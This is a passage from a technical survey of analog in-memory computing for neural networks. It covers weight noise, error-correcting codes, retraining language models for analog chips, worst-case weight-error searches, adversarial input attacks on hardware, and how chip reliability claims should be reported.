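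Ordinary analog noise makes the total slightly different from zero even when nothing is broken. If each of the four outputs can be off by 0.01, the total can be off by 0.04, and a single error is certain to show only if it exceeds 0.08. With 100 columns and one check column, that threshold rises to about 2. More check columns can lower it, and *Tight Lower Bounds on The Single-Error Detection Threshold for Analog Error-Correcting Codes* (2026) studies how far. Check columns are also noisy, and their weights can be larger than any others in the layer because they are sums.

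These codes therefore target rare, large errors and tolerate small ones. *Grid-like Error-Correcting Codes for Matrix Multiplication with Better Correcting Capability* (2025) gives stuck cells and short circuits as examples of large errors. Zhu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) write in *A New Class of Geometric Analog Error Correction Codes* that the available codes still cover only a narrow range of sizes.

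Noise injection, by contrast, needs no extra devices and handles small errors in every weight, but it requires retraining and usually reduces accuracy on clean weights somewhat. Shao and colleagues point out that a base station may store networks that others trained and may not have the data to retrain them. Noise injection also does not detect device failures. On a crossbar, a designer could combine the two methods, training the network to tolerate everyday noise and using check columns to detect large errors.

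## Language models on analog chips

A language model produces hundreds of tokens (words or pieces of words) in a row, whereas an image classifier gives one answer per photograph. At each step, the model uses the text so far to calculate a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then picks one and adds it to the end, where it becomes part of the input for the next step. This is called left-to-right, or autoregressive, generation.

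Most weight errors don't change which token is most likely, so the output stays the same. But when an error does change a token, the model generates all later tokens from the altered text. If a model writes "3 × 14 = 52" halfway through a word problem, its answer will be wrong even if the rest of the reasoning is flawless. Longer answers are also more likely to contain a changed token. If weight noise changed 0.5% of tokens independently, a 200-token answer would come out unchanged with probability 0.995²⁰⁰, or 37%. Many changes are harmless, such as "big" for "large", but few are harmless in arithmetic.

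### Filling in blanks instead of writing left to right

A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks. In each round it predicts all the blanks at once, fills in those it is most confident about and leaves the others for later rounds, when more of the text is filled in. In *Beyond Autoregression*, Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models tolerate weight noise better than left-to-right models.

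The simulations used proportional noise, modeled on errors measured on flash memory chips. In a layer whose largest weight is five times the typical one, a σ of 0.15 gives about as much total error as an η of 3%. Each run drew its errors once and kept them for every question and step, as if it took place on one programmed chip. The simulations added no noise to the table that turns tokens into numbers or to the final layer that produces the probabilities.

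To separate the effect of the writing order from differences in size and training, they trained matched pairs of small models. The next table gives their loss on new text, with and without hardware errors at an effective noise level of 0.15.

| Model | Loss without noise | Loss with noise | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 million weights, left-to-right | 3.412 | 3.451 | 1.14% |
| 45 million weights, diffusion | 3.465 | 3.494 | 0.84% |
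| 125 million weights, left-to-right | 3.183 | 3.207 | 0.75% |
| 125 million weights, diffusion | 3.236 | 3.242 | 0.19% |

The diffusion models degraded less. However, this kind of loss measures how well a model predicts tokens in existing, correct text, so the model's own mistakes never enter the context. The figures are therefore not evidence about error growth, and the diffusion models' advantage must have another cause.

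A diffusion model runs the same network many times, but averaging across those runs does not explain the models' tolerance of weight errors in the main experiments. The errors there were fixed, so averaging could not have reduced them. Feng, Ye and colleagues also tested errors redrawn in every round, which averaging could reduce, and found that these were not consistently less harmful than fixed ones.

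Feng, Ye and colleagues favor the explanation that a diffusion model can postpone difficult choices. They measured the margin of a choice as the difference in log-probability between the correct token and the most probable incorrect one. If the two have probabilities of 50% and 40%, the margin is ln(50/40) = 0.22, and if they have 90% and 5%, it is 2.9. Weight noise lowered the margin by at most 0.54 in their measurements, which is enough to reverse the first choice but not the second. Margins grew by much more than this as the model received more of the correct text.

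They also forced a model to settle a token either at the start or eight rounds later, keeping the prompt, weight errors and number of rounds the same. Waiting reduced the mismatch in the text that followed from 0.835 to 0.265 in the smaller model and from 0.85 to 0.30 in the larger one. But a diffusion model that has to choose at the start has very little context and would often choose badly even on a perfect chip, so the test doesn't show how much of the tolerance to weight noise comes from waiting.

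### Measurements on 16 flash chips

The researchers also tested two larger, existing models with about 8 billion weights each: Llama-3-8B, which writes left to right, and LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model. They used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that models usually solve by writing out the steps. A cluster of 16 flash chips did the matrix multiplications in the attention and feed-forward layers, and digital processors did everything else. The paper cautions against treating this as a complete model running on the chips.

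| Model | Rounds | Accuracy, digital | Accuracy with chips | Relative loss | Time per answer | Energy per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | – | 74.8% | 51.2% | 32% | – | – |
| LLaDA-8B | 64 | 38.1% | 22.7% | 40% | 0.73 s | 0.41 J |
| LLaDA-8B | 128 | 64.2% | 50.3% | 22% | 1.42 s | 0.80 J |
| LLaDA-8B | 256 | 70.2% | 62.8% | 11% | 2.81 s | 1.59 J |
| LLaDA-8B | 512 | 74.1% | 71.2% | 4% | 5.58 s | 3.15 J |

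At 256 rounds, the main setting, LLaDA lost 7.4 percentage points of accuracy and Llama lost 23.6. But with only 64 rounds, LLaDA lost a larger share of its accuracy than Llama did. LLaDA therefore needs more rounds to tolerate the noise better, and these take more time and energy. The paper doesn't report Llama's time or energy use, so it is unclear which model would do better with the same amount of energy.

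The prompts also differed, with eight worked examples for Llama and five for LLaDA, following the instructions published with each model. Llama had also been trained on 6.5 times as much text. The results therefore compare two particular models and are not a controlled test of two ways of generating text.

A simulation with two left-to-right models and two diffusion models is consistent with this. The left-to-right models were more accurate without noise, but they had lost their lead at σ = 0.1. At σ = 0.3, the diffusion models were ahead on all eight benchmarks. The gap was largest on GSM8K, at 45 percentage points, as expected if errors grow over the course of a written answer. But it was still 20 points on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions that require little or no writing, so error growth probably explains only part of the gap.

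### Retraining a language model for analog hardware

In *Analog Foundation Models*, Julian Büchel and colleagues at IBM and ETH Zurich adapted two left-to-right models, Phi-3-mini and the smaller Llama-3.2-1B. The noise injection resembles the method IBM had used for image classifiers, but the original training text was not available to them. They worked around this as follows:

1. The original model writes 20 billion tokens of text, starting each passage from nothing.
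2. A copy of the model reads this text with random errors on its weights and with its layers' inputs and outputs rounded to 8 bits.
3. Training adjusts the copy so that its probabilities for the next token match those of the original. If the original gives "lake" 60% and "river" 30%, the copy learns both numbers, not just that "lake" is likeliest. This is called distillation.
4. After each update, the algorithm clips the largest weights.

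The best training noise had a standard deviation of 2 to 3% of the largest weight in each column. Clipping improved robustness more than the noise did, and using both worked best. Clipping removes outliers, so the small weights take up more of the conductance range and PCM errors are smaller relative to the stored values.

The 20 billion tokens are less than 1% of the original models' training data. Training on them still took 230 hours for Phi-3-mini on 96 older Nvidia V100 processors, or about 22,000 processor-hours, and 90 hours for the Llama model. Simulating the noise and rounding made the matrix multiplications about three times slower.

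For the tests, Büchel and colleagues simulated the programming errors of IBM's HERMES chip. They ran each test ten times, drawing new errors each time. The figures in the table are percentages.

| Test | Phi-3-mini, no noise | Phi-3-mini, noise | Phi-3-mini, retrained, noise | Llama-3.2-1B, no noise | Llama-3.2-1B, noise | Llama-3.2-1B, retrained, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine benchmarks | 70.0 | 62.0 | 66.2 | 45.5 | 35.7 | 40.9 |
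| GSM8K | 79.9 | 58.5 | 71.4 | 45.8 | 22.6 | 30.8 |
| Prompts with every instruction followed | 51.9 | 44.8 | 49.8 | 49.5 | 37.7 | 41.6 |
| Harmful prompts refused | 82.0 | 73.3 | 80.7 | 77.0 | 79.1 | 87.5 |
| Harmless prompts refused | 18.4 | 11.4 | 16.5 | 8.0 | 11.4 | 16.7 |

Retraining recovered about half of the average loss. This figure slightly understates the benefit, because only the retrained models were tested with 8-bit converters. Noise lowered scores most on GSM8K, while Phi-3-mini lost only 2 points on an easy multiple-choice test. This too fits the idea that errors grow in written answers, though GSM8K's mathematics problems are also harder.

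Retraining also made accuracy vary less between simulated chips, each of which had a different random draw of the errors. On GSM8K, it cut the standard deviation of Phi-3-mini's accuracy from 8.1 percentage points to 1.0. With the original model, some chips would solve two thirds of the problems and others would solve half.

The refusal tests used XSTest, which mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that look harmful, such as how to "kill" a computer process. With weight noise alone, the original Phi-3-mini failed to refuse 27% of harmful prompts, up from 18%. The standard deviation between noise draws was 6.7 points, so a refusal test on one chip would not reliably predict the result on another. After retraining, the rate stayed close to the original model's rate without noise, although the training text contained no special safety material. The retrained Llama model refused more prompts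 of both kinds, which makes it more cautious but less useful. XSTest covers only direct requests, so these results are weak evidence of how the models would respond to users who deliberately try to get around refusals.

Generating several answers and choosing among them can offset some of the remaining loss of accuracy. On a harder mathematics test, Büchel and colleagues used a separate model to score the answers. As the number of answers grew, the gap between the noisy retrained Llama model and the original shrank by 3.6 percentage points. The weight errors were the same for every answer, but choosing tokens at random produces different answers, some of which avoid mistakes made in others.

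Earlier attempts to make language models tolerate 4-bit rounding gave less protection against analog noise. Phi-3-mini retrained for rounding averaged 60.6% under analog noise, below even the unmodified model. Büchel and colleagues' analog version, however, also tolerated rounding. It averaged 66.6% with its weights rounded to 4 bits, so it could also run on cheap digital chips.

They called for a method that avoids retraining. Karfakis and Gupta applied their weight transformation to the same two models under the same noise. Phi-3-mini reached 78.4%, compared with 79.7% for the retrained version, and Llama-3.2-1B reached 42.8%, compared with 45.5%. These averages cover four multiple-choice benchmarks and leave out GSM8K, the test on which noise had lowered scores the most. The transformation worked better on larger models. Phi-4, with 14 billion weights, rose from 27.0% to 72.2% on simulated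 ReRAM with 6-bit converters, close to its 74.4% on digital hardware. Retraining also takes more computation as models grow, so the case for it may be weakest for the largest models.

### Keeping the sensitive parts digital

Another option is to put only part of a model on analog devices. Mixture-of-experts models suit this approach. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Most of the weights are therefore unused at any moment, and storing them in analog memory greatly reduces data traffic.

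*Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) describes how to choose which parts of a model to keep digital. The parts that process every token, such as attention, hold only about 5% of the weights but are very sensitive to noise. Among the experts, those with the largest weights are the most vulnerable, because errors in writing a weight to phase-change memory (PCM) grow with the weight's size. A proof for a simplified model links large weights to experts that specialize in common tokens. Ranking experts by weight size requires no test data.

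The next table gives results for OLMoE, a model with 7 billion weights, under simulated programming errors at the size measured on HERMES and at 2.5 times that size.

| Digital part | Accuracy, measured noise | Accuracy, 2.5 times the noise | Tokens per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1% | 49.7% | 23,949 |
| Parts that process every token | 62.0% | 56.7% | 124 |
| Those parts and a quarter of the experts | 62.5% | 59.6% | 36 |
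| Everything | 63.2% | 63.2% | 11 |

The method works well for very noisy devices, but it takes a lot of energy. At the noise level of IBM's chip, moving 5% of the weights to a digital processor raises accuracy by one percentage point and uses 193 times as much energy per token as the all-analog design. The mixed design still uses 12 times less energy than the digital one, and it is much faster than the all-analog design, which processes only 768 tokens per second. The energy and speed figures are estimates, and the accuracy tests don't include drift.

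Attention also needs a working memory, called the KV cache, which stores two lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value. To choose the next token, the model compares the current position with all the keys and takes a weighted mix of the values. Most analog designs keep the cache on digital hardware because it grows with every token. If the cache is analog, the chip has to program new devices as the text grows, and each entry gets its own errors.

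Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Selective KV Cache Protection* that errors do the most harm in the cache entries for the first few tokens and the most recent ones. Recent tokens carry the immediate context. The opening token matters because attention weights must add up to 100%, and models learn to put the surplus there when nothing else in the text is relevant. An error in that token's entry therefore affects every later step.

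In a text of about 8,000 tokens, they kept the first 8 and the latest 120 digital and left the rest analog. They measured perplexity; a perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. Across nine models, keeping those tokens digital lowered the average perplexity from 33.9 to 12.0, compared with 11.1 without noise. Two very small models account for much of that drop; the other seven averaged 17.6 with all tokens analog. The choice of tokens also matters. In one comparison, perplexity was 12.6 with 128 random tokens kept digital and 10.7 with the first and latest tokens kept digital.

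Averaging repeated copies, a simpler remedy, also did well, with an average perplexity of 12.8, but the researchers estimate that it increases energy use by about 30%, compared with 3% for selective protection. They based their noise model on measurements of real chips but did not run the language models on those chips.

### Training attention, or training only a small part

Weight noise also changes a model's attention patterns. *ABNAT* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, forthcoming 2027) found that attention in an image classifier drifted furthest from its normal pattern in the last layers, and that this drift closely tracked the loss of accuracy. It therefore added a penalty to noise training for any difference between the noisy network's attention and that of a noise-free copy. At 20% proportional noise, this raised the classifier's accuracy to 70.1%, from 58.9% with ordinary noise training.

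The results for language models are much weaker. For Pythia-2.8B, the method lowered perplexity at the same noise level from 2,330 to 941. A perplexity of 941 is equivalent to choosing among 941 equally likely tokens at each step, so the model still can't write usable text. Training used only about 262,000 tokens, repeated five times, so a longer run might do better. Matching the attention in every layer adds 83% to the training time, and matching it in only the last four adds 41%.

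Adapters reduce the resources needed for training by leaving the original weights unchanged. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights. A low-rank adapter passes the inputs through, say, 16 intermediate values and adds the result to the layer's output. It has 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 weights, less than 1% as many as the layer.

*Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (Li, Ferro and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that keeps the original weights on analog devices and runs the adapters on a digital processor. During training, the original weights get new random errors for every batch, so the adapter can't learn to cancel the errors of a particular chip and can only learn to make the network less sensitive to errors in general. An operator can later switch the model to a new task by loading another adapter, without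 reprogramming the analog devices.

After ten years of simulated drift, a small question-answering model with adapters scored 85.4 on a measure of how well its answers match the correct ones, compared with 85.1 after full retraining. For Llama 3.1 8B, the adapters made up 0.52% of the weights, and training fitted on one graphics processor. Strong noise was still a problem when the model learned from its own answers to mathematics questions. At the usual noise level of 6.7%, nearly all its answers were equally bad, so the training algorithm had no better ones to reinforce. The researchers lowered the noise to 3% in both training and the main test.

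The adapters can be analog too, which avoids the extra digital processor but exposes the trained weights to errors. Li, Wu and Chen (2026) simulated devices with about 100 conductance levels in *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*. If one level corresponds to a weight change of 0.02, a training step that should change the weight by 0.003 has no effect, and neither do the hundreds of similar steps after it. They therefore add up the small changes digitally. After seven steps the total is 0.021, so the circuit moves the device by one level and carries over the remaining 0.001.

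Inputs caused a separate problem because a few are consistently much larger than the rest. The converters have to cover a wide range, so they represent the small inputs coarsely. Li, Wu and Chen rescaled the inputs and sent the eight largest through a separate path. This raised the answer-matching score of Llama-3-8B from 24.5 to 43.6, close to the 47.8 it reached with perfect converters. Without the running total of small changes, the score was 28.7. The simulation put only the attention weights of the first six of the model's 32 blocks on analog devices, and it assumed that the separate path for large inputs had no converter errors.

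## Rare and worst-case weight errors in safety-critical systems

Most of the results so far are averages over random weight errors. For a network that helps steer a car or controls a medical device, a rare chip that fails badly can matter more than the average. How badly such chips fail depends largely on whether errors in different weights are independent.

### The worst direction

Small weight errors eᵢ shift a network's output by about Σᵢ gᵢeᵢ, where gᵢ is the derivative of the output with respect to weight i. Treat the n errors as one arrow of length r and the n derivatives as another of length ‖g‖. If the angle between them is φ,

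output shift ≈ r × ‖g‖ × cos φ.

The shift is largest when the arrows are parallel and cos φ = 1. The squared cosines of the angles between an error arrow and n perpendicular directions always add up to 1. A random error arrow is equally likely to point in any direction, so the average of cos²φ is 1/n. A typical cosine is therefore 1/√n, and the worst shift is √n times the typical one.

In the exclusive-or network, which has eight parameters, the worst-case shift in the output is only 2.8 times the typical random shift, and random errors cause a shift that large on about one chip in 200. With a million weights, the ratio is 1,000. If random errors typically shift the output by 0.01, errors of the same total size in the worst direction shift it by 10. Random errors alone will not produce a shift that large, because even a shift of 0.1 is ten standard deviations from zero and would occur on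 fewer than one chip in 10²².

Much smaller shifts can still cause failures. If an input's margin is four standard deviations, about 30 chips in a million will misclassify that input.

Weight errors with a shared cause can shift a network's output far more than independent errors. Suppose a million weights all have the same derivative g and independent errors of typical size σ. These errors shift the output by about 1,000σg. A temperature change that moves every weight by 0.01σ in the same direction adds another 10,000σg. In a trained network, the derivatives have different signs and much of a shared shift cancels, but engineers can find out how much only by measuring it.

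Deliberate tampering could also align the errors, because an attacker who knows the weights can calculate the worst direction. Researchers are studying attacks on the hardware itself. For example, *PHANTOM* (Bommana, Bishnoi and colleagues, 2026) presents a power-based attack on ReRAM accelerators shared by several users, along with a countermeasure.

### Searching for the worst chip

Yan, Hu and Shi (2022), in *Computing-In-Memory Neural Network Accelerators for Safety-Critical Systems*, searched for the worst-case weight errors in simulated image classifiers. They assumed that the circuit checks and corrects each weight during writing (write-verify), which limited every error to ±0.03. The group later described this limit as less than 3%.

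Accuracy is a count of correct answers, so it has no useful derivatives. The researchers replaced it with a smooth measure of how far the correct category's output exceeds the highest wrong one, and used gradient descent to find weight errors that reduce this lead. The printed formula has the opposite sign, presumably by mistake, since minimizing it would raise accuracy. A second term in the objective penalized the largest weight error, and the researchers adjusted the balance between the two terms until that error just reached 0.03.

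For comparison, they also simulated 100,000 chips with random errors and recorded the worst one. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Network and images | No errors | Worst of 100,000 random chips | Worst found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 99.1 | 97.3 | 7.4 |
| ConvNet, CIFAR-10 | 85.3 | 60.1 | 4.3 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.1 | 88.8 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 65.2 | 25.3 | 0.0 |
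| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 69.8 | 44.0 | 0.0 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 71.6 | 66.4 | 0.1 |

The search was also much faster. For VGG-16 it took under three days, compared with 218 days for the random chips.

The random chips are better evidence of what a manufacturer would see than the worst-case search, whose near-zero accuracies don't predict how any real chip will perform. Some of the random chips are still bad enough to matter. On ImageNet, the worst random ResNet-18 lost 26 percentage points of accuracy, while the worst VGG-16 lost only 5. The search doesn't show this difference because it brings both networks to about zero. Yan and colleagues recommend testing every programmed chip instead of a sample. The random results alone justify this advice, since a sample of a few hundred chips would probably miss a failure that affects one in 100,000.

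The worst LeNet would be easy to catch in such a test because it classified most digits as a 1. But a monitor that flags low-confidence answers would miss it, because the network's average confidence was 0.90 when it was wrong and 0.47 when it was right.

### Defenses against the worst case

Yan and colleagues then tried two kinds of training, ordinary noise injection and adversarial training. Adversarial training searches for the worst weight errors at each training step and trains the network with those errors in place. It resembles sharpness-aware minimization, but it searches longer and limits the error in each weight separately. The next table gives the worst accuracy that the search found after each kind of training.

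| Network and images | Ordinary training | Noise injection | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 7.4 | 18.6 | 98.3 |
| ConvNet, CIFAR-10 | 4.3 | 63.7 | 67.1 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.0 | 32.8 | 34.8 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.0 | 3.6 | 7.4 |

Adversarial training nearly solved the problem for LeNet, but it helped the larger networks little more than noise injection did. Even the 98.3% is not a guarantee, because a search can prove only that accuracy may fall to a certain level, and a different search might find worse errors.

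Writing the weights more precisely also helps, but it takes longer. An ordinary ResNet-18 needed weight errors below 0.005, a sixth of the usual limit, to keep its worst-case accuracy loss on CIFAR-10 within 5 percentage points. Adversarial training relaxed this limit to 0.008. On Tiny ImageNet, the worst-case accuracy of ResNet-18 was below 20% even with a limit of 0.001.

### Training for the worst 1% of chips

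A year later, the group put the probability of the worst case below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and chose a more realistic target. In *Improving Realistic Worst-Case Performance of NVCiM DNN Accelerators*, Yan, Qin and colleagues (2023) measure the 1st percentile of accuracy, the level that 99% of chips exceed. They simulate 10,000 chips, sort them by accuracy and take the hundredth from the bottom. These runs estimate the percentile to within about 0.9 percentage points. Studies of average accuracy generally use around 300 runs.

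The TRICE training method changes noise injection in two ways. It caps positive random errors at two standard deviations, leaving negative errors unchanged, and it searches for the best noise strength during training. Three copies of the network train side by side with different noise strengths. After each pass through the training data, the algorithm tests every copy on 300 simulated chips, continues from the copy with the best 1st-percentile performance, and narrows the range of strengths.

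The table gives the 1st percentile of LeNet's accuracy on handwritten digits, with the hardware noise converted to the relative noise level η.

| Hardware noise (η) | Ordinary training | Noise injection | TRICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7% | 70.7 | 95.6 | 96.0 |
| 4.1% | 38.2 | 87.6 | 90.6 |
| 5.5% | 19.8 | 66.0 | 77.8 |
| 8.2% | 8.6 | 23.1 | 38.5 |

Ordinary noise injection thus improves results on the worst chips as well as the average, and it accounts for most of the gain. TRICE adds 3 points at a noise level close to that of IBM's phase-change devices. It adds more at higher noise levels, but the worst chips remain unusable at those levels. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the largest improvement over noise injection was 26 points.

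The paper's explanation for the improvement is doubtful. According to its analysis, cutting off the positive errors gives the noise a negative average, which increases the first derivative of the loss, and a larger first derivative improves the low percentiles. But a larger first derivative makes the loss more sensitive to errors. For one weight with an error of standard deviation 1 and a loss whose second derivative is 1, the loss increases by more than 3.3 on one chip in 100 if the first derivative is 0. If the first derivative is 1, that threshold rises to 5.0. The cutoff also shifts the average error by only −0.0085 standard deviations. The search for the noise strength may explain more of the gain. It covered levels up to twice the hardware's, while the ordinary method was restricted to the hardware's level, and stronger noise often helped in the Sandia tests.

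Yan (2023), in *Compute-in-Memory based Neural Network Accelerators for Safety-Critical Systems*, later reported that combining this noise with adversarial training improved worst-case accuracy by up to 33%. The group's most recent summary, *When Small Variations Become Big Failures* (Qin, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), uses the worst case to show the danger and the 1st percentile as the goal for engineers.

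### Rewriting only the sensitive weights

Write-verify makes chips more alike, but it is slow. *SWIM* (Yan, Hu and Shi, 2022) reports that programming a ResNet-18 this way can take more than a week, and proposes checking only the weights that matter most.

To rank the weights, it uses the second derivative of the loss. At the end of training, the first derivatives of the average loss are close to zero, so errors raise the loss by about

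½ Σᵢ Hᵢᵢeᵢ²,

where Hᵢᵢ is now the second derivative of the loss with respect to weight i. The formula leaves out interactions between weights. One pass backward through the network gives all the second derivatives, at about the cost of computing ordinary gradients once.

In the SWIM simulations on LeNet, the second derivative had a correlation of 0.83 with the accuracy lost to an error in a weight, while the size of the weight barely predicted the loss. Size was a good predictor in the mixture-of-experts models because errors in phase-change memory grow with the weight, whereas the LeNet simulations gave every weight the same noise.

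The method first writes all the weights without checking them. It then corrects the most sensitive 5%, tests the network's accuracy, and continues with the next 5% until the accuracy is acceptable. The results below are for LeNet at the study's highest noise level, with 3,000 simulated chips per row.

| Weights checked | Share of the write cycles | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between chips |
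|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 94.5% | 2.2 points |
| Chosen at random | 10% | 94.9% | 1.9 points |
| Most sensitive | 10% | 98.1% | 0.16 points |
| All | 100% | 98.6% | 0.08 points |

The last column matters most for reliability. Using a tenth of the write cycles needed for full checking removes more than 90% of the variation between chips. On larger networks with less noise, the same share kept average accuracy within 0.5 points of full checking for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and within 3 points on Tiny ImageNet.

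The worst-case study relied on a limit on every weight's error, which selective checking does not provide. Because the ranking reflects the average loss on the training images, a weight that matters only in a rare but dangerous situation may rank low and stay unchecked. A designer could calculate the second derivatives separately for such situations and check the top weights from both rankings.

### What a proof can cover

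A formal guarantee would establish that no combination of errors within a given limit can change an answer. For the exclusive-or network, this takes only a few lines. Suppose no parameter is off by more than t. For the input (1,1), the first hidden neuron's output is then at most 1.5 + 3t and the second's at least 0.5 − 3t, so

y ≤ (2 + t)(1.5 + 3t) − (6 − t)(0.5 − 3t) = 26t.

The answer stays "no" as long as 26t is below 0.5, which means t must be below 0.019. The network tolerates larger errors on the other three inputs, so it is certain to answer all four correctly within this limit. The guarantee requires write-verify or another method that puts a firm limit on the errors, because Gaussian errors are unbounded.

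*Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) derives worst-case limits on the margin between two categories when weight errors affect one layer, several chosen layers or all layers. It also derives a training loss from this theory.

Limits of this kind tend to become too cautious in deep networks. If a neuron has 100 incoming weights of size 0.1, an uncertainty of ±0.01 in every input could become ±0.1 in its sum. Real errors partly cancel, but a simple proof must include this tenfold growth at every layer, so the calculated uncertainty is 100,000 times larger after five layers.

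More careful mathematics can reduce this excess, but the searches by Yan and colleagues show a limit on what any proof can guarantee. They found weight errors within ±0.03 that make an ordinary ResNet-18, with 11 million weights, misclassify every CIFAR-10 test image, so no valid proof can guarantee a correct answer on any of those images when errors that large are allowed. After adversarial training, a proof could cover at most about 35% of them. For LeNet, with about 105,000 weights, a proof could cover a much larger share, because the search could not lower its accuracy below 98% after adversarial training.

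For larger networks, a statistical guarantee is more realistic. If 300 randomly chosen chips all pass a test, the manufacturer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all chips would fail it. The calculation does not depend on the size of the network.

### Attacks on the inputs

An adversarial input is one that someone has altered slightly to cause a wrong answer, for example by changing pixels in an image of a road sign. As with weights, a small change to every pixel in the worst direction affects the network's output far more than random noise of the same size. Analog noise appears to make such attacks harder.

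Lammie and colleagues tested this on IBM's HERMES chip with a small image classifier for CIFAR-10. They used three attacks:

- **Projected gradient descent** changes many pixels in small steps, following the gradient of the loss.
- **Square** changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that work.
- **OnePixel** changes a single pixel.

An attack's success rate was the share of correct answers that it turned into wrong ones. For all three attacks, the original network in software was the most vulnerable, followed by the same network after noise training, a 4-bit digital version and the chip. The chip was also the least accurate on unaltered images, at 84.3% compared with 88.4% for the original. The success rate doesn't reflect this lower accuracy because it includes only images that the network classified correctly before the attack.

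In this comparison, the researchers used a simulation of the chip to design the attacks on it, but attacked the other versions directly. They therefore ran another test in which the attacker has the chip. The attacker sends 2,000 random inputs through each crossbar, estimates the stored weights from the outputs, records the signals between layers and uses both to calculate gradients. On 1,000 test images, these attacks succeeded more often than the simulation-based ones, but still less often than attacks on the digital version.

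Some of this protection is probably real, because noise training made the network harder to fool even in software, where it ran without noise and the attacker had exact gradients. Noise can also undo an attack that barely succeeds. If an altered image pushes the output 0.1 past the decision threshold and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, the noise restores the correct answer 31% of the time. At 0.4 past the threshold, this falls to 2%, so noise mainly forces the attacker to make a larger change.

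The rest may arise because noise makes attacks harder to find, not because fewer exist. Noise hides the gradient, and it can also mislead attackers using Square and OnePixel, which need no gradient but depend on judging whether each change helped. *On Noise Stability and Robustness of Adversarially Trained Networks on NVM Crossbars* (Tao, Roy and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier simulations in which much of the protection disappeared once the attacker had the hardware. A convincing test would let the attacker run each image many times, because averaging 100 runs cuts the noise that changes between runs tenfold. Fixed errors offer no lasting protection against an attacker who can measure them, although they make an attack designed for one chip less effective on others.

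The best-established defense is to train the network on altered images, but this combines poorly with analog hardware. In simulations, Tao and colleagues found that moving networks trained this way to analog crossbars reduced their accuracy on unaltered images about twice as much as it did for ordinary networks. The hardware raised accuracy under strong attacks by someone unaware of it, by 20 to 30% for Square and 5 to 10% for projected gradient descent, but it made the networks more vulnerable to weak Square attacks.

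Lammie and colleagues expect the natural protection to shrink as devices become less noisy. A safety case should therefore not rely on it.

### What a reliability claim should report

A useful claim includes the average, the spread between chips, a low percentile, and the number of chips tested. Testing five chips, as the Edinburgh arrow-reading study did, can rule out only failure rates above 45% with 95% confidence, even if all five pass. Showing with the same confidence that fewer than one chip in a million fails would require testing about three million chips without a failure.

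Such numbers can only come from simulation, so the claim also depends on how well the noise model describes rare errors and errors that share a cause. Feng and colleagues fitted the noise model in their KV cache study to measurements of hundreds of chips and checked it against held-out measurements. This is good practice, but a close match for common errors is weak evidence about errors that occur in one device in a million.

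The percentile should apply at the end of the period between recalibrations, at the chip's operating temperatures. A factory test can't identify chips whose devices will drift unusually fast. Regular self-tests with stored inputs can catch some of these chips later. *Neural in-memory checksums* (Parrini, Soliman and colleagues) proposes a way to detect and correct errors during operation in safety-critical uses.

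Finally, the claim should include separate results for the inputs on which a mistake is dangerous. If 1% of the test images show a pedestrian at night, a chip that misses all of them loses only one percentage point of overall accuracy. It could pass a test of 1st-percentile accuracy and still be unsafe to use in a car.
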